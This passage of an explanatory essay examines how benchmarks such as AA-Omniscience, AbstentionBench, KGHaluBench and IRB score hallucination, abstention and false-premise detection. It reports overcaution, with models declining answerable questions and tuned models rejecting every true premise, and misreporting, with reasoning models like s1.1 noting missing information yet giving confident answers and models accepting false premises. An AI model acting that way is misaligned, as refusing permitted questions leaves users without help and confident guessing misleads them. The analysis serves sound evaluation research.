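Scores then rose quickly. Claude 4.1 Opus had led with 4.8, and Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33 on the same version of the test. In October 2026 the company replaced that version with a harder one. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated models, along with 600 that it had published so that developers could test their own systems. It also added new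 questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because of these changes, and scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

The grader has also changed, first to Gemini 3 Flash and then, in August 2026, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The August update covered several tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it slightly raised scores on its overall ranking, which it attributed to more robust grading, and left the order of models largely the same.

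The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the three leaders on each measure:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

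"Max" and "xhigh" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis again published a sample of the questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.991. The public sample is therefore a good substitute for the full test, at least until developers train on it. If a model later scored higher on the public questions than on the private ones, that would be a sign that its developer had trained on the public ones.

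These measures are easy to confuse. Argon, Google's earlier model, has the lowest hallucination rate, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, based on its top net score. Carbon's net score of 54 out of 100 and its hallucination rate together imply an accuracy of about 59% and an error rate of a little under 5%. The article also took the net score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information, but Carbon's main shortcoming on this test is limited knowledge. About 37 of the 46 points it lost come from questions it declined or answered only in part, and 9 from errors.

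### Two ways to score 46

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have almost the same net score but behave very differently. Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70.0%, while Argon has 48.3% and 4.3%. The decimals come from a third-party listing, because Artificial Analysis' summary gives whole numbers. The two sources agree on Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score and on Argon's hallucination rate. Argon's accuracy comes only from the listing. It can't be much higher than 48.3%, because a net score clearly above 46 would have put Argon in the top three.

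Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 answers 68.4 correctly. It answers 70% of the remaining 31.6 wrongly, which makes 22.1 errors, and declines or partly answers the other 9.5. Argon answers 48.3 correctly and only 4.3% of the remaining 51.7 wrongly, which makes 2.2 errors. Subtracting errors from correct answers gives net scores of 46.3 for Fable 5.1 and 46.1 for Argon.

Fable 5.1 gives about 20 more right answers and about 20 more wrong answers than Argon. Whether the extra right answers are worth the extra wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The next table uses the estimates above to score both models and Gemini 4 Carbon at other penalties.

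| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | 56 | 47 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 | 42 |
| 9 | 90% | −131 | 18 | 28 |

Fable 5.1 leads Argon by 20 points at *L* = 0, where only accuracy counts, but trails by 40 at *L* = 3. The two tie at a penalty of 1.01, which happens to be almost exactly the value Artificial Analysis chose. Among the three models, Fable 5.1 leads up to a penalty of roughly 0.6, Carbon from there to about 4.4, and Argon beyond that. Someone who wants ideas to check against a reference book might prefer Fable 5.1, but someone who will act on the answers without checking them has good reason to prefer one of the others.

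This rescoring assumes that the models would give the same responses under every penalty, but they might not. All three answered a prompt that said only that abstaining is better than being wrong. If Argon were told to make its best guess, it would presumably attempt many of the 49.5 questions that it declined or partly answered. If it got 41% of them right, it would match Fable 5.1's accuracy. If the prompt stated a penalty of 3, Fable 5.1 might decline more questions. To match Argon's 42 points, it would have to abstain on about 13 of the 22 questions it got wrong and still answer all the ones it got right.

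The two models could be equally good at judging what they know, but Argon may need more confidence before it answers. A test with one prompt records only one point on each model's trade-off between right and wrong answers, which isn't enough to tell which model has the better trade-off. To separate judgement from caution, we would need several runs with different stated penalties for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose, or a record of the answers Argon would have given to the questions it declined.

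### How the hallucination rate can mislead

Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate has a weakness that a small invented example brings out.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Abstained | 10 | 60 |
| Error rate | 10% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate | 10 / 20 = 50% | 20 / 80 = 25% |
| Net score | 70 | 0 |

Model B makes twice as many errors as model A, and half of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with one in nine for model A. Yet model B's hallucination rate is half as high, because the rate divides errors by the number of questions a model did not answer correctly. Model A has so few of these questions that its 10 errors make up a large share of them.

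The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. If model A learns the answers to 5 of the 10 questions it used to decline, it will have 85 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 5 abstentions. Its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 67%, even though it gives no more wrong answers than before.

There is still a case for the hallucination rate, because it can distinguish models that have the same plain error rate. If one model gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong, and another gets 20 right, 10 wrong and abstains on 70, both have an error rate of 10%. Their hallucination rates are 100% and 12.5%, because the first never abstains when it lacks the right answer and the second usually does. Jackson and colleagues wanted to capture this difference. They suggest that a model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems with a search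 tool, because it tends to abstain when it lacks an answer, and the question can then be passed on.

Even for that purpose, the comparison between models is not quite fair, because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. Fable 5.1's 70% is calculated on the third of the test that it didn't answer correctly, and Argon's 4% on about half of the test. Mistakes may also be hardest to notice on the questions that a knowledgeable model can't answer correctly. A fairer comparison would count only the questions that neither model answers correctly. The rate also doesn't detect over-abstention. Every question in the test has an answer, but a model lowers its hallucination rate by declining a question, whether it would have got that question right or wrong.

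The weakness matters beyond this one test, because the rate feeds into Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a widely watched ranking that combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis doesn't put the net score into the Index. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the test contributes up to 15 points out of 100:

contribution = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

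Model A contributes 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 points. After it learns five more answers, with no extra errors, it contributes 8.5 + 1.7 = 10.2, so its overall mark falls. This happens whenever the error rate is more than twice the square of one minus the accuracy. By the figures above, Fable 5.1 just meets this condition, with an error rate of 22% against a limit of 20% for its accuracy. This is an odd property in a ranking that developers want to top. In practice, though, the net effect on a real model may well be positive, because teaching it more facts would also correct some of its wrong answers, which helps both parts of the formula.

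The split also separates models with equal net scores. Fable 5.1 earns about 8.3 points for the Index and Argon about 9.6.

### The model that never answers

A model that declined every question would have a net score of zero, which at launch would have placed it fourth of 36, ahead of GPT-5 and every other model that gave more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but reply that no model came close to this. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. They also suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for each error. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of zero.

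The reply is fair as far as the launch ranking goes, but a developer with a weak model could still raise its net score by making it decline more. Halving the penalty would leave the silent model's score at zero but raise the others. At *L* = 0.5, all four models in the launch table would have scored above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4 at about 20, GPT-5 at 14 and Haiku at 5. But the lower penalty would also have made the test more tolerant of guessing, which it is meant to discourage, because answering would be worthwhile at anything above 33% confidence. GPT-5 would have overtaken Haiku as a result.

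Whether zero is too generous a score for a model that never answers depends on whether a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If it does, a user who asked only these questions would have been better off with no answers than with those of 32 or 33 of the 36 models. Few users are in that position, because these questions are much harder than most of what people ask. The simplest way to avoid overrating a model that never answers is to read accuracy alongside the net score, since its accuracy is also zero.

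A model that never answers would do better on the Intelligence Index. Its hallucination rate would be zero, so it would get 5 of the 15 points. Under the same weights, GPT-5 would have scored slightly lower with its launch figures.

### General ability and reliability

Jackson and colleagues compared models' net scores with the Intelligence Index of the time and found that a high rank on one didn't guarantee a high rank on the other. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Index but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so much. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that had fallen behind on general tasks, did well on AA-Omniscience. In the launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues reported its hallucination rate as 51%, among the lowest at the time.

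In the AA-Omniscience results, among models with published parameter counts (the number of adjustable values inside the model), larger ones were generally more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, a small model, had a better net score than some models of its size or larger. The net score combines knowledge, which tends to grow with a model's size, with willingness to guess, which seems to depend more on how its developer trained it.

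The link between Index score and net score looks slightly closer at the top of the current tables. Tom's Hardware reports Index scores of 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 57 for GPT-6 Astra and 49 for Claude Fable 5.1. Carbon and Opus 5.5 also come first and second on net score. But Fable 5.1 comes third on net score despite being eight points behind Astra on the Index, and Astra is not among the first three. Some of the agreement also arises because AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the Index. The launch comparison didn't have this overlap, because the Index then consisted of ten other tests.

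## AbstentionBench: declining questions that have no answer

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model has reason to abstain only when it doesn't know the answer. Other questions, like the earlier one about the train, call for abstention no matter how much the model knows. Suppose a dog's owner says that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The model can't calculate the dose because the owner hasn't given the dog's weight.

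Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) at Meta built *AbstentionBench* to test this second kind of abstention. It has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, and they ran it on 20 models.

### The questions

AbstentionBench contains 20 datasets. Seventeen come from a shortlist of 82 found by searching for research on abstention and uncertainty. The other three are based on the maths and science tests GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU. For each question in those tests that opens with some background, they include both the original and a copy without the background. One of these copies asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, but doesn't give the ladder's length or any other speed.

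The questions fall into six overlapping types. The last column gives the share of unanswerable questions on which Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, abstained.

| Type | Example | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
| Stale | What is the current audience score of the latest *Rings of Power* season? | 95% |
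| Subjective | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? | 73% |
| Underspecified context | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | 69% |
| Underspecified intent | When did we last miss the NCAA tournament? | 82% |

The next section covers separate tests for false-premise questions. The "stale" label depends on the date. In one dataset, a question counts as unanswerable if its answer changed between the October and December 2024 versions. A model trained since then may know the new answer, and a model with a search tool could look it up, so evaluators would need to update these labels for current models.

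### Recall, precision and over-abstention

Two of the usual measures look at unanswerable questions and abstentions, and a third looks at answerable questions:

abstention recall = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions

abstention precision = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all abstentions

over-abstention rate = abstentions on answerable questions / all answerable questions

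The third definition follows *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026). It is looser than over-abstention as defined earlier, because a question is "answerable" here if an answer exists, even if the model might have got it wrong.

The next table applies the measures to five invented models on a test with 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. Because there are 100 questions of each kind, the first two columns are also the recall and the over-abstention rate as percentages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

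| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 70 | 10 | 88% | 78% |
| Sparing | 50 | 5 | 91% | 65% |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Always abstains | 100 | 100 | 50% | 67% |
| Never abstains | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The model that always abstains has 100% recall but 50% precision, because half of the questions it declines have answers. Its F1 is slightly higher than the sparing model's, even though the sparing model is clearly more useful. Subtracting the over-abstention rate from recall avoids this problem. The discerning model then scores 60, the sparing model 45, and the other three zero.

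Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If the test had only 5 unanswerable questions for every 100 answerable ones, the discerning model would on average decline 3.5 unanswerable questions and 10 answerable ones. Its precision would fall from 88% to 26%, while its recall and over-abstention rate would stay the same. Since most questions people ask presumably have answers, high precision on a test with many unanswerable questions doesn't show that needless refusals will be rare in practice.

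Papers also differ in how they define recall. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) include wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator, because they think the model should have declined those questions too. If the discerning model got 15 answerable questions wrong, its recall under this definition would be 70 / (70 + 30 + 15), or 61%. The figures below use the first definition.

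### Results on the 2025 models

Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, had the highest average recall, at 71%. GPT-4o had 69%. Size made almost no difference within the Llama 3.1 family, where the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had 66%, 64% and 68%. Recall varied much more between datasets, from near-perfect on a set of unknowable facts to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the experimenters had deleted everything about the patient.

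Most models had close to 100% precision on most datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues infer from this that models rarely over-abstain, and they focus on recall. They are probably right about these models, but over-abstention rates would have been better evidence, for the reason given above.

### Does training to reason make abstention worse?

The paper's best-known result is about reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Two of the tested models are ordinary chat models that other developers later trained to reason, so each can be compared with the original chat model.

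| Model before and after reasoning training | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

The abstract reports an average drop of 24%. By these figures, that is 24 percentage points (the mean of 20 and 28), or a relative loss of about 35%. Recall also fell on the maths and science questions, the kind of problem reasoning training is supposed to help with.

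In its working on the ladder problem, s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing. It then tried 5 metres because textbook problems often use that length, tried other lengths, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and gave 6√2 metres per second as its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally tell, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't.

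Longer reasoning didn't improve abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. They suspect the cause is the reward used in training, which favours definite answers. Rewarding a model only for solving problems doesn't teach it that some can't be solved.

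The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. To make s1.1 stop reasoning, the experimenters inserted the words "Final Answer:", which may have pushed it to answer. Other comparisons show much smaller losses. Tülu 3 was released as a series of models from successive stages of training. The stage that rewards verifiably correct answers cut average recall from 67% to 66% in the larger model and from 53% to 51% in the smaller one. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 66%, close to the best chat models, but there is no public version without the reasoning training to compare it with. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect. On the science questions, its recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

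### Asking the model to abstain

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that developers can put before the user's messages. Kirichenko and colleagues used one to tell models to reply "I don't know" when there is too little evidence for an answer, and to ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. Recall rose for both chat and reasoning models, and precision did not fall significantly.

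This prompt is easy to add, and a developer who expects unanswerable questions should probably use it. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves models' ability to reason about uncertainty. It also describes most of the question types in the test, so it may help less with kinds of missing information it doesn't list.

The earlier paper *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) found a clearer loss of accuracy when it tested GPT-4 Turbo with three increasingly strict instructions about abstaining. On one dataset, the model's recall, the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined, rose from 33% to 51% and then 62%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 48% to 43% and then 38%. Some of this loss may be worthwhile if the model also gave fewer wrong answers, but reporting recall alone would hide it.

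### Models from 2026

AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun on current models. The closest substitute is a much narrower test by Wilcox and colleagues, who wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic. Each question comes in two versions. One offers the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining is the only correct choice. Eight models answered both versions three times. The table shows six of them, and its precision figures can be calculated from the other columns.

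| Model | Abstained, right answer removed (recall) | Abstained, right answer present (over-abstention rate) | Difference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 63.0% | 11.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 48.5% | 2.5 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.5% | 41.3% | 6.2 | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.9% | 36.1% | 10.8 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 6.4% | 3.9 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1% | 0.2% | 1.9 | 91% |

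Astra has the highest recall, but mostly because it abstains often overall. Sol has by far the highest precision of the six models shown, but it missed 98% of the cases where it should have abstained. The difference column is more informative. The differences are small for every model, and only those for Astra and Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

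Astra's over-abstention rate of 63% is high, but many of those abstentions may have been sensible. The published scores imply that when the right answer was available, Astra chose it about 34% of the time, chose a wrong one about 3% of the time and abstained on the rest. It was right on roughly 90% of the ones it attempted. Sol, which almost never abstained, got about 58% right, some by luck, so Astra probably also declined questions it could have answered.

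When the right answer was removed, Astra abstained on only about 11 of the 34 questions it had answered correctly. It presumably picked a wrong option for most of the others. The format may partly explain this, because "I abstain from answering" is not an obvious way to say that all the options are wrong. Models also wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientists reviewed them, so some options marked wrong may be right. The test provides little evidence of how these models would respond to the dog's owner.

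### Error against coverage

A curve of error against coverage can show whether Astra or Sol is the better judge of its own answers. A single result doesn't show this, and the same was true for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon on AA-Omniscience.

To draw the curve, an evaluator collects the model's answer to every question and a measure of confidence in each answer, such as a percentage the model states. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, then supposes the model had given only the first answer, then only the first two, and so on. Each step gives one point on the curve. Coverage is the share of questions answered so far, and error is the share of those answers that are wrong.

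Suppose two models, A and B, each get 6 of 10 questions right. If we sort each model's answers by confidence, A's wrong answers come fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth, and B's come first, fourth, sixth and ninth.

| Coverage | Error among attempted answers, model A | Error among attempted answers, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 70% | 29% | 43% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

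At full coverage, the two models have the same error rate. Model A's error rate falls as it answers fewer questions, because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, whereas model B would gain little by abstaining. If someone tested model A at 70% coverage and model B at 30%, their error rates would look almost the same, at 29% and 33%.

The curve changes shape when some questions have no answer, because every attempt at one is an error. If half the questions in a test are unanswerable, even a perfect model can have zero error only up to 50% coverage. Its error then rises to 33% at 75% coverage and 50% at full coverage.

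Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, show why methods should be compared at the same coverage, the share of questions a model answers. They asked GPT-5 mini questions about obscure facts, all of which had answers. Allowing the model to say "I don't know" cut the error among attempted answers from 53% to 22%, but coverage fell from 97% to 29%. Their own prompt, which asks for a confidence figure, announces points for each outcome and adds principles such as truthfulness, had an error of 36%. This isn't directly comparable with the 22%, because coverage was higher, at 56%. Sorting answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56% gave an error of 32%, so on this model the simpler method did slightly better. On Llama 3 8B, permission to say "I don't know" left a coverage of 0.2%.

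They also made the model guess at every question it had declined. Those guesses were missing for Argon. When allowed to say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini had declined 88% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. The second figure measures over-abstention in the strict sense.

The curve depends only on how a model's answers rank by confidence, so a model that reports 99% confidence when it should report 60% can still have an excellent curve. If a model gives most answers the same confidence, those answers can't be ranked against each other. The curve also describes what a developer could achieve by setting a confidence cut-off, which may differ from what the model does when a user asks a question.

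### Recognising an abstention in free text

Multiple-choice tests can include an "abstain" option. With free-text responses, a grader has to decide whether the model abstained, and responses often both answer the question and hedge. AbstentionBench defines abstention broadly. A response counts if it expresses enough uncertainty, points out a problem with the question, or answers each of several possible readings. For stale questions, even an approximate answer counts if the model adds a disclaimer about its knowledge.

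*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower rule for abstention. Each prompt requests a 200-word overview of a person or thing that includes three specified facts. A first filter, run on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, labels each response "Abstained" or "Answered". The label is "Abstained" if the model refuses, deflects or avoids giving the information, or if it offers only generic disclaimers without the required details. Any response that meaningfully answers the question is labelled "Answered", even if it includes a disclaimer.

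The two sets of rules would probably label these invented replies to the 2050 Olympics question as follows.

| Reply | AbstentionBench | KGHaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has chosen a host yet. | Abstention | Abstention |
| Probably India, but nobody has chosen a host yet. | Abstention | Answer |
| India. Please note that I can make mistakes. | Unclear | Answer |

The second reply is honest and perhaps more helpful than the first. The third contains a stock phrase that a model could add to any answer, and a grader that accepted it would reward models for using the phrase. A separate label for hedged answers would avoid forcing these replies into two categories. The people who checked AbstentionBench's grader had such a label, "partial abstention", but the grader itself can output only yes or no.

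That grader, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. It found 83% of the real abstentions (recall), and 86% of the responses it marked as abstentions were real ones (precision). At those rates, a model that truly declined 70 of 100 unanswerable questions would get credit for about 61. A two-point gap between models, such as that between Qwen and GPT-4o, therefore means little. The grader's prompt also includes the dataset's own label for whether the model should abstain. Although the prompt includes a warning that this label can be wrong, the label could still bias the grader toward the expected verdict and raise both recall and precision. The human check covered answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to general questions, so it didn't test the grader on reasoning models or maths problems.

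Robertson and colleagues had people check the filter's next step, which compares the response with a description of the subject, but they don't separately report how accurately the filter spots abstentions. These labels affect the scores considerably because an abstention earns one point out of three. A model that always abstained would score about 33%, which is higher than 6 of the 25 models they tested. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both recognised the subject in 39% of responses, but Llama abstained on 31% of the questions and described the wrong thing on 30%, while Gemma abstained on 3% and described the wrong thing on 59%.

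GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which Robertson and colleagues call over-abstention. Some of these refusals may well be over-abstention, but the instructions told models to decline if they didn't know the subject well enough. The models were not then required to guess at the questions they had declined, so there is no way to tell how many they would have answered correctly.

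## IRB: questions built on false premises

AbstentionBench gives a model the same credit for saying "I don't know" as for correcting the false premise. That is too generous for the earlier question about why Norway left the European Union, because "I don't know" leaves the user believing that Norway was once a member.

A model can correct the premise, abstain, or accept the premise and answer. Accepting it is the worst response, but evaluators disagree about how much credit an abstention deserves. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes a grading prompt with only two scores, 1 for challenging the premise and 0 for treating it as true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, use a scale from 1 to 5. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, give credit only for the words "False premise question". The table applies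 these rules to three invented replies to the Norway question.

| Reply | AbstentionBench | Two-score prompt | Wang and colleagues | IRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway has never been a member. | Credit | 1 | 4 or 5 | No credit without the set phrase |
| I don't know. | Credit | Unclear | 3 | Not attempted |
| Mainly because of a dispute over fishing rights. | No credit | 0 | 1 | Incorrect |

IRB's rule is less harsh than it looks, because the prompt includes an instruction to use the phrase. But a model that only suspected an error somewhere in the question could use the phrase and get full credit without explaining what was wrong or telling the user anything about Norway. IRB therefore measures whether a model detects a false premise but doesn't test whether it can correct one.

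Tests with false-premise questions became common in 2023. FalseQA contained questions with false premises and questions with true ones, and used both to train models. CREPE took its questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of those questions had a false premise. FreshQA, which mainly tests whether models keep up with changing facts, also included some false-premise questions. People had to write or label most of these questions. IRB automates that work, so it can produce new questions once models have learned the old ones.

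### How IRB makes a premise false

IRB starts from Wikipedia sentences that cite a source. A language model rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense on its own, then checks that the cited page supports it. The model also breaks each sentence into small units, each with two items and the relation between them. For example, a sentence saying that Cristiano Ronaldo made his debut in the Spanish league on 29 August might produce the unit (Cristiano Ronaldo, made his debut on, 29 August).

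To make an ordinary question, the program hides one item, which becomes the answer, and has the model write a question from the rest. To make a false-premise question, it also changes one of the items that remain visible. The rules depend on the type of item:

| Item | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Random surname | Cristiano Ronaldo → C. Smith |
| Date | Wrong interval before the question date | 30 November 2024 → 2 years ago |
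| Country | Random country | Japan → Vietnam |
| Quantity | Different number | 1.5 → 2.8 |

One resulting question is "What geological formation located in Peru contains fossils of Sinoeocrinus lui?" The program presumably replaced the real country with Peru.

Some of these changes produce errors less obvious than the one about Norway. A model with no information about a certain C. Smith may be unable to determine whether he is invented or just obscure. "I don't know" is then an honest reply, but IRB gives it no credit. A model might also name the formation where the fossils really occur without mentioning Peru. IRB marks that reply incorrect, even though it contains true and useful information.

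Do and colleagues ran the program on 2,000 recent articles. It produced 1,838 questions in 16 hours for about $18. They kept 1,000 questions, 800 with valid premises and 200 with false ones. Student reviewers checked 200 questions chosen at random, and 189 met all the criteria. Most of the other 11 were badly formed.

### Results with and without documents

Each model answered the questions twice, once from memory and once with five documents that a search program had retrieved from the collection of cited pages. The prompt gave the date, asked for the shortest possible answer, and told the model to reply "False premise question" if the question contained a false assumption. Ordinary users don't give that warning. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-Next-80B graded the answers, and the scores below are averages of their grades. GPT-4.1 mini was also one of the tested models, so some of the answers it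 graded were its own. The overall figures for valid premises are calculated from the published subgroup figures.

| Model | Valid premise, with documents | False premise, from memory | False premise, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 83% | 24% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 mini (medium) | 80% | 8% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 39.5% | 22.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 72% | 31% | 20.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80% | 11.5% | 14.5% |
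| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 12.2% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 1% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79% | 10% | 1.5% |

With documents, the models' scores differ by up to 11 points on questions with valid premises and by almost 50 on questions with false ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 would look nearly equal on a test without false premises. The documents made both GPT-5 models much better at detecting false premises but made four of the other models worse.

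DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout have the best scores from memory, but Do and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to label questions of any kind as false-premise questions. They don't report how often the two models mislabelled valid questions. They also don't separate the failures on false premises into acceptances and abstentions, so GPT-4.1, which scored 2.8%, didn't necessarily accept the other 97%.

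### The four retrieval conditions

Do and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether the model had been right from memory and whether the search had found the right documents. For a false-premise question, the right documents are those that support the original fact, since a model could use them to spot the change.

The percentages in the table are the share of correct answers with documents. The counts in brackets are calculated from these percentages, because Do and colleagues don't report the number of questions in each group. The half comes from a question on which the two graders disagreed.

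| Condition | Right from memory? | Right documents? | GPT-4.1, valid | GPT-4.1, false | GPT-5, valid | GPT-5, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Yes | Yes | 97.4% | 0% (0 of 1) | 96.9% | 85.2% (23 of 27) |
| Resilience | Yes | No | 68.9% | 100% (1 of 1) | 87.9% | 69.2% (9 of 13) |
| Augmentation | No | Yes | 87.7% | 3.4% (4.5 of 134) | 84.4% | 46.3% (50 of 108) |
| Hopeless | No | No | 52.7% | 0% (0 of 64) | 53.7% | 36.5% (19 of 52) |

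In the redundant condition, GPT-4.1 scored 97.4% on valid premises and 0% on false ones, but the 0% is based on a single question, as is its 100% in the resilience condition. GPT-4.1 detected only two false premises from memory, and the search found the right documents for one of them. GPT-5's 85.2% is based on 27 questions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 66% to 96%.

Do and colleagues suggest that relevant documents make a model more likely to answer, whereas obviously irrelevant ones make it rely on what it learned in training. They therefore describe the resilience condition as the one where models do best on false premises. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B all did better in the redundant condition, and by the same reconstruction no model had more than 27 false-premise questions in the resilience condition.

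The augmentation condition is much better evidence. In it, a model that didn't detect the false premise from memory is given documents that support the original fact. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of valid questions in this condition and flagged about 3% of 134 false premises. GPT-5 answered 84% and flagged 46% of 108. Both models were much better at extracting an answer from a document than at detecting that the document contradicted the question.

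The name "hopeless" is misleading because both models answered more than half of the valid questions there. Do and colleagues think other documents may contain the answer or help the model recall it.

### Why a test needs true premises too

A model that replied "False premise question" to everything would score 100% on IRB's 200 false-premise questions. To catch this, evaluators need to ask similar questions with true premises and count how many the model wrongly rejects:

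wrongful rejection rate = true-premise questions whose premise the model disputes / all true-premise questions

IRB's 800 valid questions could be used to check whether a model wrongly rejects valid premises, since a model that disputed every premise would get all of them wrong. But accuracy on these questions doesn't separate wrongful rejections from ordinary mistakes and abstentions, so a moderate tendency to dispute premises is hard to detect.

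The control works best when the two sets of questions differ only in whether the premise is true. If all the false-premise questions were about medicine and all the true ones about geography, a model could do well by disputing anything medical. Syn-QA², one of four datasets that Wang and colleagues used, keeps the sets closely matched by changing one name in a known fact. One of its questions is about the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe, and the true counterpart presumably names Goethe's actual mother.

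### What it costs to catch more false premises

Wang and colleagues tested ways to make models better at catching false premises and measured how these affected replies to questions with true premises. The table shows results from Cancer-Myth, a set of questions that cancer patients might ask. The models answered 100 questions with false premises and 100 with true ones, without any documents. A correction means a score of 4 or 5 on their scale. A rejection means that the model called a true premise false or spent most of its reply doubting it.

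| Model and method | False premises corrected | True premises rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain question | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt tuned on false premises only | 97% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt tuned on both kinds | 50% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, first asked whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, plain question | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 89% | 100% |

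A program tuned the prompts by repeatedly rewriting the standing instructions and keeping the versions that scored best. When it used only false-premise questions, the resulting prompt made Gemini correct almost all the false premises but also reject three quarters of the true ones. When it used both kinds of question, the correction of false premises improved less, but the wrongful rejections of true premises almost disappeared.

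Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, had the most extreme result. Qwen corrected 89% of the false premises, but it also rejected every true one. The training data may explain much of this. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its true-premise questions, so Wang and colleagues took the true-premise training examples from a general science dataset. Qwen could have learned that any question about cancer has a false premise.

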